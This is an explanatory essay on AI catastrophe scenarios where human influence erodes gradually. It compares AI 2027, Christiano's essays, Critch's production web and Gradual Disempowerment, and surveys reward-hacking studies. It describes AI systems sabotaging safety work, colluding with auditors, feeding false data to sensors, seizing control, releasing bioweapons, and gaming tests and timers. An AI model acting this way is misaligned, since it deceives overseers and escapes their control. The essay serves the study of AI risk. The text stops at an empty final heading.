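# AI catastrophe stories in which human influence erodes slowly, with no decisive turning point

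## What a catastrophe without a turning point is

In a slow-erosion story about catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI), human influence declines through many small steps, none of them decisive. Companies, governments and private citizens hand work and decisions to AI systems because the systems are better or cheaper at them, and eventually people can no longer change their society's direction. This can happen without anyone planning it. In a takeover story, by contrast, AI systems seize control through an identifiable act or a short sequence of acts, such as a coup or the release of a biological weapon.

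*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that scenarios of AI risk mostly portray a fairly sudden loss of human control. The paper describes a gradual loss instead, arguing that institutions will stop serving people once they no longer need people to function. Earlier writers had described similar declines under several names and over very different time spans.

### The basic terms

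An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A person can recover from the theft of a car, but not from a fatal crash or a life sentence, which leaves the prisoner alive without any chance of the life he or she hoped for. An existential catastrophe is a loss of that kind for humanity as a whole. The loss must be permanent, so Bostrom counted even a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade as horrible but recoverable.

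Slow-erosion stories usually end in something like permanent human disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats this endpoint as separate from extinction and from the irreversible collapse of civilisation. Disempowerment in this sense requires people to lose both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic means of regaining it. They might still be alive and even prosperous.

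The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), defines an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and excludes a series of events that are bad in sum. His definition rules out every slow-erosion story, however badly it ends. Bostrom's definition concerns the outcome, regardless of how it came about. That seems the better choice, since people who have permanently lost their future are no better off for having lost it gradually.

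An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. Similarly, a salesman whose employer wants satisfied customers may pursue his commission instead, by selling people insurance they do not need. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the term to economies and states, which they call aligned to the degree that they satisfy what people want. A society can therefore become misaligned even if every AI system in it follows its instructions exactly.

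A proxy is a measurable target that stands in for what people care about. Reported crime, for example, is a proxy for actual crime, and a police chief judged on the reported figure can lower it by making the streets safer or by making complaints harder to file. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano bases an account of catastrophe on the gap between proxies and what people care about. He also contrasts reported life satisfaction with a good life, and wealth on paper with real control over resources.

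Delegation means handing a task or decision to an AI system, whether or not a person keeps formal authority over it. A household that lets an AI assistant do the weekly shopping has delegated the shopping, even if somebody still taps "approve" on every order. This is harmless as long as the household can go back to choosing its own groceries. Similarly, Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone does not disempower a society, because its people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

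Effective influence is the power to change what happens, which people can lack even when they hold the office that is supposed to confer it. A sports club president who signs whatever accounts the treasurer prepares, without understanding them, has the title but little influence. Christiano imagines the same gap in an automated army, where commanders issue an order one day and nothing happens.

### One story of each kind

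*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed takeover story that appeared online on 3 April 2025. It is written as a forecast in dated episodes and draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the team's material to make it readable.

The scenario opens in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants that order food and add up spreadsheets. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, focuses on AI that speeds up AI research, and by early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50 per cent faster than they would without AI help. China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026 and steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 model in February 2027. In March OpenBrain has Agent-3, a superhuman programmer, and runs 200,000 copies. By June most of the company's human researchers can no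 longer contribute anything useful.

Agent-4 arrives in September 2027. It does AI research better than any person, its 300,000 copies make a year's algorithmic progress every week, and it is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks and could check honesty only in narrow areas, so it pursues task success and further AI progress. It obeys the company's written rules only where it must, as a profit-minded chief executive obeys regulations. Researchers write a memo about signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety work, and in October somebody leaks it to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the government puts its own people on a joint oversight committee. With a Chinese rival two months behind, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

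That vote leads to the "race" ending. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. By December 2027 leading politicians and generals are consulting Agent-5 for hours a day, and the narrator says this was probably the last month in which humans could have kept control of their future. During 2028 Agent-5 directs special economic zones, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems negotiate a joint successor, Consensus-1, and both countries celebrate it as a peace settlement. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases biological weapons in major cities because the remaining humans are in the way of further building, and most people die within hours.

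In another ending, called "slowdown", the developers solve the technical problem of alignment. The oversight committee of executives and officials then ends up in control, as the authors explained in an interview with the national-security publication Lawfare. This is power concentration, in which a few people control nearly everything.

The authors did not present all this as probable. In a note added in November 2025, they said that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. One of them, Eli Lifland, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements about the future are more likely to be true, but that working events out in detail yields specific hypotheses. Lifland thought this was worth doing even when a particular hypothesis is unlikely.

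A slow-erosion story takes less space. The following one puts together developments that Kulveit and colleagues describe:

Firms let AI systems choose their suppliers, staff and investments because rivals that do so decide faster. Governments under pressure from rival states let AI systems handle administration, policing and the drafting of laws. Output grows, crime falls and elections take place on schedule, while wages shrink as a share of income and politicians turn to AI systems for advice on legislation. Once taxes come mainly from the profits of AI, officials have less reason to heed voters, and protest has little effect because security services can forecast unrest. In the end people still vote, own shares and hold office, but they can no longer change anything important, and nobody can identify the day they lost that ability.

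The two stories differ in the AI's intentions. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 and its successors secretly work towards control, whereas the account by Kulveit and colleagues requires no coordinated power-seeking by AI, only firms, ministries and individuals who each respond to their own incentives. *AI 2027* also has an event with a clear date, the killings of 2030. But the two stories have much in common, because for two and a half years before the killings, officials nearly always accept what the AI recommends, managers manage in name only, and the economy booms. Without the biological weapons, the middle of the scenario would read as a story of slow erosion in which an AI is also scheming.

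### Bangs and whimpers

Writers on existential risk often call sudden endings "bangs" and gradual ones "whimpers". The words come from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men" (1925), which closes with the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". Bostrom borrowed them in 2002, with credit to Eliot and to a book on general relativity by the philosopher John Earman, for a classification of existential risks into four kinds:

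- Bangs: intelligent life from Earth dies out in a relatively sudden disaster, whether by accident or by design. Nuclear war is an example.
- Crunches: human life continues, but humanity never develops into "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives.
- Shrieks: some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
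- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation arises and then evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until the things we value have disappeared or all but disappeared.

In this scheme, takeover by a badly programmed superintelligence is a bang if the superintelligence kills everyone and a shriek if it builds a future around the wrong goals.

Bostrom thought two whimpers had a significant probability. One was conquest by hostile aliens, which counted as a whimper only because a civilisation spread over many galaxies would take so long to destroy. The other was evolutionary, and later writers on AI took it up. Bostrom sketched it in an appendix. Machine intelligences and minds uploaded to computers could copy themselves almost instantly, so evolution among them could run far faster than among humans. Some of these beings, which Bostrom called hobbyists, would spend part of their resources on activities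 that people value but that bring no competitive return, while others would put everything into growth.

The hobbyists would die out unless property rights held almost perfectly, in which case they would keep what they owned but shrink as a share of the whole. A society could tax the non-hobbyists to offset their advantage, but it would then fall behind societies that did not. Bostrom therefore thought that the only way to avoid this outcome might be a single decision-maker at the highest level, which he called a singleton, such as a democratic world government. He added that the process might take a long time, but that choices made soon could determine whether it ever starts.

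Christiano kept Bostrom's word "whimper" but changed most of its meaning. He used "going out with a whimper" for a world in which machine learning gets ever better at pursuing measurable targets and human intentions matter less and less. "Going out with a bang" was his term for a further danger, in which influence-seeking AI systems stop cooperating and automated systems fail one after another. His whimper happens to ordinary people living under corporations, police forces and legislatures, and does not require a posthuman civilisation first. Bostrom feared that the things people value would vanish, whereas Christiano feared that people would lose control of events. A society could lose that control and still have plenty of music and games, at least for a while.

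Strictly speaking, a world of ordinary people under institutions they cannot steer looks more like what Bostrom calls a crunch than a whimper. It could count as a whimper if the AI systems themselves were a form of posthumanity, which Bostrom seems to allow for in a footnote. Kulveit and colleagues still cite the evolutionary whimper as a forerunner of their argument, and they have some reason to, because competition drives the decline in both.

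### Slow, gradual and undramatic

The word "whimper" makes it easy to confuse three separate claims: that the technology advances slowly, that people lose influence slowly, and that no decisive event occurs. The main accounts combine these claims in different ways.

| Account | Technical progress | Loss of influence | Decisive event |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Superhuman programmer to superintelligence in nine months | Probably beyond recovery after December 2027 | Yes, the killings of mid-2030 |
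| Bostrom, evolutionary whimper | Rapid evolution among minds that copy themselves | Possibly very long | None |
| Christiano, "whimper" | Several years or less; faster is worse | Gradual, with no set length | Perhaps none that people would agree on |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Incremental, with no sudden jump needed | Gradual, with no set length | None |
| Kasirzadeh, "accumulative" risk | No superintelligence needed | Builds up through many smaller harms | Yes, a triggering shock |

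In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and economic disruption gradually weaken society until a modest shock triggers an irreversible collapse. Because the collapse is abrupt, this is not strictly a slow-erosion story.

Conversely, a loss with no decisive event can be quick. Suppose that every month a government hands over to AI systems one twentieth of the decisions its officials still make. No month stands out, but after three years the officials make about 16 per cent of the decisions they started with (0.95 to the power of 36), and after four years less than 9 per cent. The share of decisions is only a rough guide to effective influence, since the few that remain might be the important ones.

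Some people who expect a gradual loss of human influence expect it soon. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth to human-level AI in a way that leads to extinction. Critch placed four fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040 and expected the last people to die in the decade after. These figures are one person's judgement, but they show that "gradual" can describe a process that many people now alive would see from beginning to end. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that economies, cultures and states have in the past changed radically within a few years.

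A catastrophe without a turning point still needs at least enough time for institutions to adopt AI. Christiano thinks the problems he describes get worse when AI advances quickly, and he is worried even if the transition lasts several years. But if progress were fast enough, he expects events to look more like the conventional takeover, because AI would have no time to spread through the economy and the same failures would happen inside a single laboratory.

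Even without a decisive event, any permanent loss of human influence must have at least an approximate point of no return, after which no realistic effort can restore that influence. People may not notice when it passes. In *AI 2027* it probably falls in December 2027, during a holiday season of rising output and general optimism, and can be identified only in hindsight.

Two questions remain about slow-erosion stories: whether they are right, and how people tell and receive them. These questions are hard to separate. Bostrom suspected in 2002 that films and novels lead people to overrate the dangers that make good stories, and he suggested giving boring possibilities more credence to compensate. If he was right, people will tend to think a catastrophe without a climax is less likely than it is. But plenty of boring predictions are also false, so the case for slow erosion has to rest on the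 mechanisms that would bring it about.

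## The case that measurable targets displace human aims

Christiano published *What failure looks like* in March 2019. It describes what might happen if AI improves over several years and nobody learns how to build AI systems that try to do what their users want. In the discussion below the essay, he said that in his median outcome people solve this problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He called the story in Part I a whimper and the one in Part II a bang.

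### How targets and aims come apart

Part I begins with the difference between persuading people and helping them. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try out many messages and repeat the ones that work, without understanding why they work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Trial and error therefore suits goals that people can measure easily and soon. For other goals, somebody has to understand what is going on. Christiano gives five pairs:

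| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping that person work out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Adding to what that person knows |
| Higher reported life satisfaction | A good life |
| Fewer reported crimes | Fewer crimes |
| More wealth on paper | More effective control over resources |

Companies and governments already tend to favour goals that are easy to measure. Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this tendency, because it can try a huge number of strategies and repeat whatever scores well. People now also steer society by thinking and arguing about the future they want. He expects these arguments to have less influence as machines trained by trial and error get better at reasoning.

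He describes this drift in several institutions. Companies serve their customers while that is most profitable, but eventually they profit more by manipulating customers, capturing regulators, and even by extortion and theft. Investors who want to change the world with their money end up with advisers who merely persuade them that they have. Police forces reduce complaints by hiding their failures and intimidating people who might complain. Legislatures pass laws that seem to deal with problems, and in the end they make it hard for voters to see the problems at all.

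For a while people can repair the damage by choosing better targets and banning the worst manipulation. But as the systems grow more complicated, people find it too hard to design better targets and hand that job to AI as well. An AI system that designs targets by trial and error needs a target of its own, such as minimizing scandals over the next ten years. It can meet that target by hiding wrongdoing as well as by preventing it, so the new target has the same problem as the old ones. Eventually any large reform would lower the scores of millions of AI systems, so they work against it. A state that stops using these systems on its own falls behind economically and militarily.

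### A police force with a target

In a hypothetical city, victims report all 1,000 crimes that occur each year. The police force can divide 100 units of effort between preventing crime and discouraging complaints. Each unit of prevention, such as patrols, stops one crime and therefore one report. Each unit used to discourage complaints, for instance with longer forms, stops three reports but no crimes.

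| Use of the 100 units | Crimes | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| All on prevention | 900 | 900 |
| Half on each | 950 | 800 |
| All on discouraging complaints | 1,000 | 700 |

A police chief whose job depends on reducing the number of reported crimes will discourage complaints. In a city with 1,000 crimes, all of them reported at first, this cuts reports by 30 per cent to 700 without making anyone safer. If the chief of a similar city spends everything on prevention instead, crimes and reports both fall to 900, and that chief looks worse despite having prevented 100 crimes.

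The number of reports may once have been a good target. Suppose the force at first knows only clumsy ways to discourage complaints, which remove half a report per unit. Prevention removes one report per unit, so it is the best way to cut both reports and crime. The target fails once somebody finds a way to discourage complaints that removes more than one report per unit, and a system that searches through huge numbers of strategies is likely to find one.

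The city can respond by hiring auditors. If they find a share *p* of the suppressed reports and add them back, a unit of effort spent discouraging reports removes only 3(1 − *p*) reports, and prevention lowers the count more once *p* exceeds two thirds. If the force then discovers a method that removes six reports per unit, the threshold rises to five sixths. Penalties can lower the threshold. For example, if every suppressed report the auditors find counts as two, the original method removes 3 − 6*p* reports per unit, and finding just over a third is enough. Larger penalties reduce the required share further, but never to zero.

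*Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) describes CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and police activity, and that influences officers' pay and promotion. Cities became much safer at first, but officers later under-reported and misreported crimes. Clarke, citing a podcast, says that in one year New York's reported crime was down 80 per cent, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 per cent. Even 40 per cent is a large improvement, and the tampering was discovered. Clarke worried that machine learning systems would be harder to catch doing the same, because they are difficult to inspect. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that such systems are easier to inspect than human beings, so replacing individual officials with AI need not make an institution more opaque.

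### Systems that seek influence

In Part II the AI systems no longer pursue the target. Training tries out a vast number of behaviours and keeps those that score well. Christiano later gave the example of a system that wants paperclips in the very long run. It could reason that scoring well now will help it get paperclips later, and training would then keep it. The score does not distinguish it from a system that wants what its developers want.

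Christiano did not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. It could be common, because many different goals would lead a system to do so, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes systems gradually, so they might settle on roughly the right behaviour before any of them is clever enough to pretend to behave well. Tests for trustworthiness may not help much, because they also reward systems that only appear trustworthy.

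Influence-seeking systems make themselves useful at first. Occasionally one fails, as when an automated company takes its investors' money and disappears. If people deal well with the small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would prompt a serious response. Eventually society relies on so many automated systems that it could not recover if many failed together. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster causes some of them to fail, which makes conditions worse for the rest, and the influence-seekers no longer gain by cooperating. If people survive the breakdown, they live alongside powerful systems that they cannot remove.

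The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted this scenario in the discussion under *What failure looks like*. He argued that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose, so they have reason to police one another. He pointed out that the world might not recover if every world leader launched a coup on the same day, but that this is unlikely unless the leaders can coordinate. Another commenter, Wei Dai, offered a counterexample from China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without much coordination. Ngo later reread the essay, found it too vague about what the automated systems do, and lowered his confidence in the scenario.

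Both parts happen because people select AI systems by measured performance. Christiano sees no clear line between a system whose target has broken down completely and one that was never pursuing the target. When Carl Shulman, who works on AI risk, pressed him on whether the slow story in Part I ends with robot armies, Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps about a year later. Part I describes the last period in which people could still have changed the outcome. Christiano has since written that power-seeking by misaligned AI is the main way its problems become permanent, which would make the gradual decline mostly the run-up to a takeover.

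### Competition between automated companies

Andrew Critch attributed the decline to the market rather than the targets. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a "production web" of automated companies in a "multipolar" world, meaning one with many powerful AI systems and none in overall charge.

The story begins with management software that analyses a company's cash flow, communications and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Soon it manages the staff directly. Companies that automate less fall behind. Mostly automated companies in construction, property, materials and utilities trade more and more with each other because they can negotiate faster, and within a few years most of them have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Banks run by people are too slow for these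 companies, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Legal cases against the companies are also hard to bring, because competition law mainly covers harm to consumers and the companies sell people a wealth of goods very cheaply. By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. Humans die out as farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

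Critch tells several versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more companies and boom, and the stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Critch calls this kind of process "robust" and "agent-agnostic", meaning that it continues regardless of who carries out the steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front.

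Competitive pressure keeps the production web going in much the same way, because fast producers grow and slow ones disappear. Fixing or closing one company's AI would achieve little, so Critch also wants to reduce the pressure and design more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. Similarly, if cities gave bigger budgets to police forces with fewer reports, a chief in the invented example who refused to discourage complaints would end up with a smaller force.

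Christiano agreed that competition makes companies produce and reinvest as much as they can, but he did not see why companies whose AI served the shareholders would stop passing the proceeds on to people. Critch replied that boards would give up regular meetings with their automated chief executives because they slowed the company down, even though each board wished all the others would stop doing this. They disagreed partly about how much efficiency companies would lose by preserving human values. Christiano thought they would lose very little, while Critch expected companies that ignored those values to gain an important advantage early on. If the loss is as small as Christiano thought, companies under human direction can easily compete.

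### Monitoring that is itself deceived

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) follows attempts at repair in much more detail. AI systems run factories, investment funds and weapons programmes, and their work becomes so complex that people can judge it only by results. Some of the early results are fake. An AI adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. An AI-run factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent quarterly revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city but corrupt communications so that everything looks fine from outside.

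People respond sensibly by penalising AI systems for any fraud that comes to light later, auditing the auditors, and installing so many cameras that tampering with one will show up on a hundred others. The fixes work, and life gets better in every way that people can measure. But each fix trains the systems to avoid trouble that someone would eventually detect, which is slightly different from avoiding harm. Machines also build more and more of the sensors and communication lines. Some AI auditors never report a problem, while more sceptical ones always warn of one they cannot demonstrate in terms people would understand, and people grow numb to the warnings. In the end AI systems seize the sensors and the data centres, feed them good news for ever, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

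That ending strictly makes this a takeover story, although no report records the decisive act. The story adds to Part I an explanation of how careful, well-funded monitoring could still fail. In terms of the police example, the share *p* that the auditors find drops to almost nothing, so the size of the penalty makes no difference. Christiano did not present the story as his forecast. He made the technical problem harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, and placed the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He also assumed that the world goes from slightly strange to unrecognisable in about three years, which leaves people little time to solve the problems.

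### Whether people could keep correcting the targets

The argument depends on people losing the ability to correct targets, and several readers of *What failure looks like* immediately questioned this. Donald Hobson argued that systems which learn by trial and error have to make their mistakes in public. If an AI system reduced crime reports by lengthening the forms, people would quickly notice. It would need many rounds of patching before it found a trick that nobody noticed, and after several scandals people would adopt such systems more cautiously. Hobson did not expect the result to be much worse than modern capitalism.

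YouTube's recommendation algorithm offers some evidence for this view. It started out maximising clicks, and the company later modified it to learn from human feedback. But repeated patching also selects for tricks that people miss. Hobson was considering systems only a little better than those of 2019, which could learn what people object to only by provoking them. A system that can predict people's objections does not need to cause scandals to learn what they are.

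Shah and Shulman both expected AI to help with the repairs. Shah thought people would use it to improve their own reasoning. Shulman argued that a long period of partial failure is unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as manipulation by social media. If they had already lost the power to do so, he argued, they would lose nearly everything. A commenter called SoerenMind replied that partly aligned systems might pursue the wrong thing in this work too, so the plan is most plausible where people can check the solutions. The difficulty of checking probably varies a good deal between tasks. Engineers can check a bridge design more easily than they can produce one, but checking whether a new law will improve a country over twenty years is about as hard as working out the answer yourself.

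Other readers asked why AI should make an old problem worse. Tobias Baumann observed that organisations have always pursued what they can measure, and that a system with general intelligence should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wondered whether the essay described the future or the present. Christiano conceded that AI need not prefer measurable goals, but he was concerned about current machine learning, which mostly tries things and does more of what works. Jan Kulveit, later lead author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggested that human values might be complex combinations of easily measured goals and models of the world, in which case good proxies could represent much of what people care about.

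The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). Economists have long studied how people fare when they hire agents they cannot fully observe. The extra amount that agents earn from their hidden knowledge is called agency rent. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still find only modest losses. Hanson imagined a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing advisers, and doubted that the child would do worse with cleverer ones.

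Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson put this to Christiano for *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). He answered that he expected agency rents to make AI systems collectively richer, and that people would usually get richer too unless a conflict broke out. But people would lose their share of influence over the future, just as Hanson's young monarch could grow wealthy under a brilliant regent and never rule. Carlier and Davidson also found only two papers in which the employer is less rational than the agent, and noted that most models assume enforceable contracts. Stuart Armstrong had already argued, in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if…* (2019), that people cannot count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents. The economic research therefore gives little support to either side.

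People might also recognize that a target is bad and still fail to replace it. Clarke lists several reasons: competitors gain from keeping the target, the people who profit from it lobby against reform, and the published figures look good enough that people can sincerely doubt anything is wrong. These reasons mainly explain delay, but Clarke thought the delay could become permanent once society had lost the skills to manage without the AI systems, or once the systems themselves resisted change.

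### AI systems that game their targets

Existing AI systems exploit gaps in how people measure their work, scoring well without doing what was intended. Researchers call this reward hacking. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites cases found by the testing organisation METR, in which leading models exploited visible tests and cached answers and interfered with an evaluation's timer.

The behaviour varies widely between models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave AI agents tasks that required software tools and recorded how often they took an illegitimate shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never did, and still completed more than 85 per cent of the tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had a rate of 13.9 per cent. Stronger models have since replaced all three, but the result shows that a capable system need not cheat often. DeepSeek-V3, a close relative of R1-Zero, had a rate of only 0.6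 per cent. R1-Zero had gone through additional reinforcement learning, or trial and error against a score, so the comparison fits Christiano's account of where the problem comes from. But it covers only one family of models, and *EvalSafetyGap* treats it as only suggestive.

More training does not always help. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested models in small text-based environments, each with a score the model could observe and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. Leading models often did well on the observed score and badly on the hidden one, without any training on these tasks. Further reinforcement learning on smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, did not correct this because the models settled on a rewarding strategy before they had come across the safe one. In an environment about interrupting the agent, some models got a high hidden score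 only because they had misunderstood the situation.

A model that rarely cheats may still be able to. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports coding experiments in which visible cheating appeared only in models that also showed, under direct questioning, that they understood the difference between passing the tests and solving the task. Safety behaviour partly suppressed the cheating, while training to follow instructions seemed to strengthen the understanding. This understanding is not necessarily alarming, since a model with good aims could have it too, but a model that does not cheat could also be held back by a restraint that might fail elsewhere.

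AI also already does some of the auditing. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) calls current methods for evaluating reward hacking underdeveloped and says they often rely on language models to read another model's reasoning afterwards. Christiano's AI auditors therefore exist in a limited form, although researchers can still check their verdicts against the code.

Together these experiments give good support to the first step of Christiano's argument, that optimising an imperfect measure tends to produce systems that exploit it. They are much weaker evidence about whole societies. The experimenters knew the real goal and could compare it with the score, but nobody can make the same comparison for a legislature. Societies also have protections that a test environment lacks, including courts, newspapers and rival firms. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares a badly specified reward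 to an incomplete contract, which economists regard as unavoidable. People have done business under incomplete contracts for centuries because someone could usually notice a serious breach and act on it. None of these experiments tests whether people could still do so if AI systems also ran most of the courts, newspapers and firms.

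## The case that institutions stop serving people they no longer need

Christiano and Critch describe how institutions that run on AI could come to harm people. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, starts with why institutions serve people at all. It argues that economies, states and cultures have done so largely because they could not function without people's work, taxes, service and attention. If AI can supply all of these more cheaply, institutions lose that reason to look after people.

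The paper appeared in January 2025, and a version with a blunter title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, followed in July at the machine learning conference ICML. The paper claims only that today's institutions give people much of what they want, and that nothing guarantees this will continue. It does not claim that these institutions are just or that they satisfy everyone.

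People influence institutions by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy, which Kulveit and colleagues call explicit control. Institutions also depend on people, and this affects what institutions do even when nobody is trying to steer them. A café owner who needs staff has to offer wages that somebody will accept, and a government that needs taxes has a reason to keep its people healthy enough to earn. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence matters more than explicit control, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. Explicit control also depends partly on institutions needing people, since a strike achieves little against a company that can run without workers.

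### Work and spending

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and by Kulveit and colleagues' figures, labour's share of income stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. People therefore produce and buy most of the economy's output. The paper's example is a cup of coffee. Farmers, hauliers and baristas work mainly for their own benefit, and together they make sure a customer can get one. The customer can pay because he or she also does work that somebody values.

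Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other jobs. A calculator still needed someone who knew which sum to do, but AI may be able to choose the sum as well. Firms would then have reason to prefer AI, because they can copy a trained system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Firms also pay social security contributions and meet safety standards for human workers, but have few equivalent costs for AI. Expecting automation can also speed it up. If students think AI will soon read X-rays, fewer will train as radiologists, and hospitals will need the AI sooner.

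Wages may give little warning. In a simple simulation in the paper, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer through shares or state benefits while having less say in economic decisions. If a pensioner's income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold, the pensioner can buy twice as much, but their share of the economy falls to a fiftieth of what it was. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, so food and housing become too expensive even though entertainment costs almost nothing. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

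### Culture

The paper uses "culture" broadly, for beliefs, habits and values as well as art and media. Ideas have always needed people to pass them on. Useful ones, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, often spread because they helped the communities that adopted them. Harmful ones spread too, but a community with a sufficiently harmful culture tended to lose out to its neighbours, and this limited the damage. Duvenaud later gave the example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he described as believing in no violence and no sex. (A crusade against them also had something to do with their disappearance.)

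AI systems can write, select and pass on ideas without human help, so an idea could in principle spread among them even if it only harmed people. Kulveit and colleagues give the early, mild example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies would then behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

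AI could also speed up cultural change. Societies took years to learn how to deal with spam and addictive apps, and they would have less time if AI kept producing new temptations and conspiracy theories. People might still enjoy more human art than ever, even as their influence declined. The paper compares this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which are livelier than before thanks to modern technology but have little influence on the states around them.

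This is the most speculative part of the paper. Sydney shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one model to another through published text, but people did most of the spreading because they found it funny or alarming. Companies also noticed and now usually adjust their public models to prevent it.

### The state

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their populations. A government that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the communities they come from risks a coup. Judges and officials use their own judgement when they apply the law.

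AI could replace people in all these roles. Besides the pressure from rival states, governments have their own reasons to allow this. Automated administration is cheaper, and an AI official does not take bribes or build up a personal following. But replacing people would also make governments depend less on their citizens.

The change in incentives is clearest in taxation. A hypothetical state collects 100 in taxes and can spend 10 on schooling that raises its wage-tax revenue by 20 per cent.

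| | Mostly wage taxes | Mostly taxes on AI profits |
|---|---|---|
| Wage taxes | 70 | 20 |
| Other taxes | 30 | 80 |
| Extra wage taxes from schooling | 14 | 4 |
| Cost of schooling | 10 | 10 |
| Net gain | 4 | −6 |

The schooling costs 10 and returns 20 per cent of wage taxes, so it breaks even when those taxes are 50. It makes money when they are 70 and loses money when they are 20. The second state is just as rich and could easily afford the schools, but it no longer makes money on them.

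But governments also pay pensions and nursing costs for people who will never repay them in taxes, partly because those people vote. If the second government values the votes it wins with good schools as much as 6 in revenue, the schooling breaks even again. So the argument also depends on explicit control weakening. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen as politicians rely on AI and the law grows too complex for citizens to follow. That is plausible but harder to establish than the change in tax revenue, because voters can still remove a politician who takes all his advice from an AI system.

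### Defences that weaken one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence institutions have on each other can harm people as easily as protect them. For example, people might hope the state will protect them by taxing and regulating companies, but companies can also influence the state. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to influence both public policy and attitudes to smoking. An AI industry with far more money could do the same, and each success would make it richer.

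Even a successful defence can move the problem elsewhere. If a state taxes AI profits and pays everyone a basic income, people keep their spending power but depend for it on a state that no longer needs them. If it regulates AI-made culture, it gains power over what citizens read and hear. Giving voters more direct control would help against an unresponsive government, but it would also let AI-driven culture influence the state by shaping what voters want.

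In the tobacco example, though, governments did eventually tax cigarettes heavily and restrict advertising, and smoking fell in many countries. Links between institutions therefore do not by themselves make things worse. The argument depends on companies, governments and individuals all having reasons to push in the same direction. Its proponents think they already do: AI companies lobby against regulation, states compete in AI research, and some people with AI partners want to reduce the stigma around those relationships.

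### The comparison with oil states

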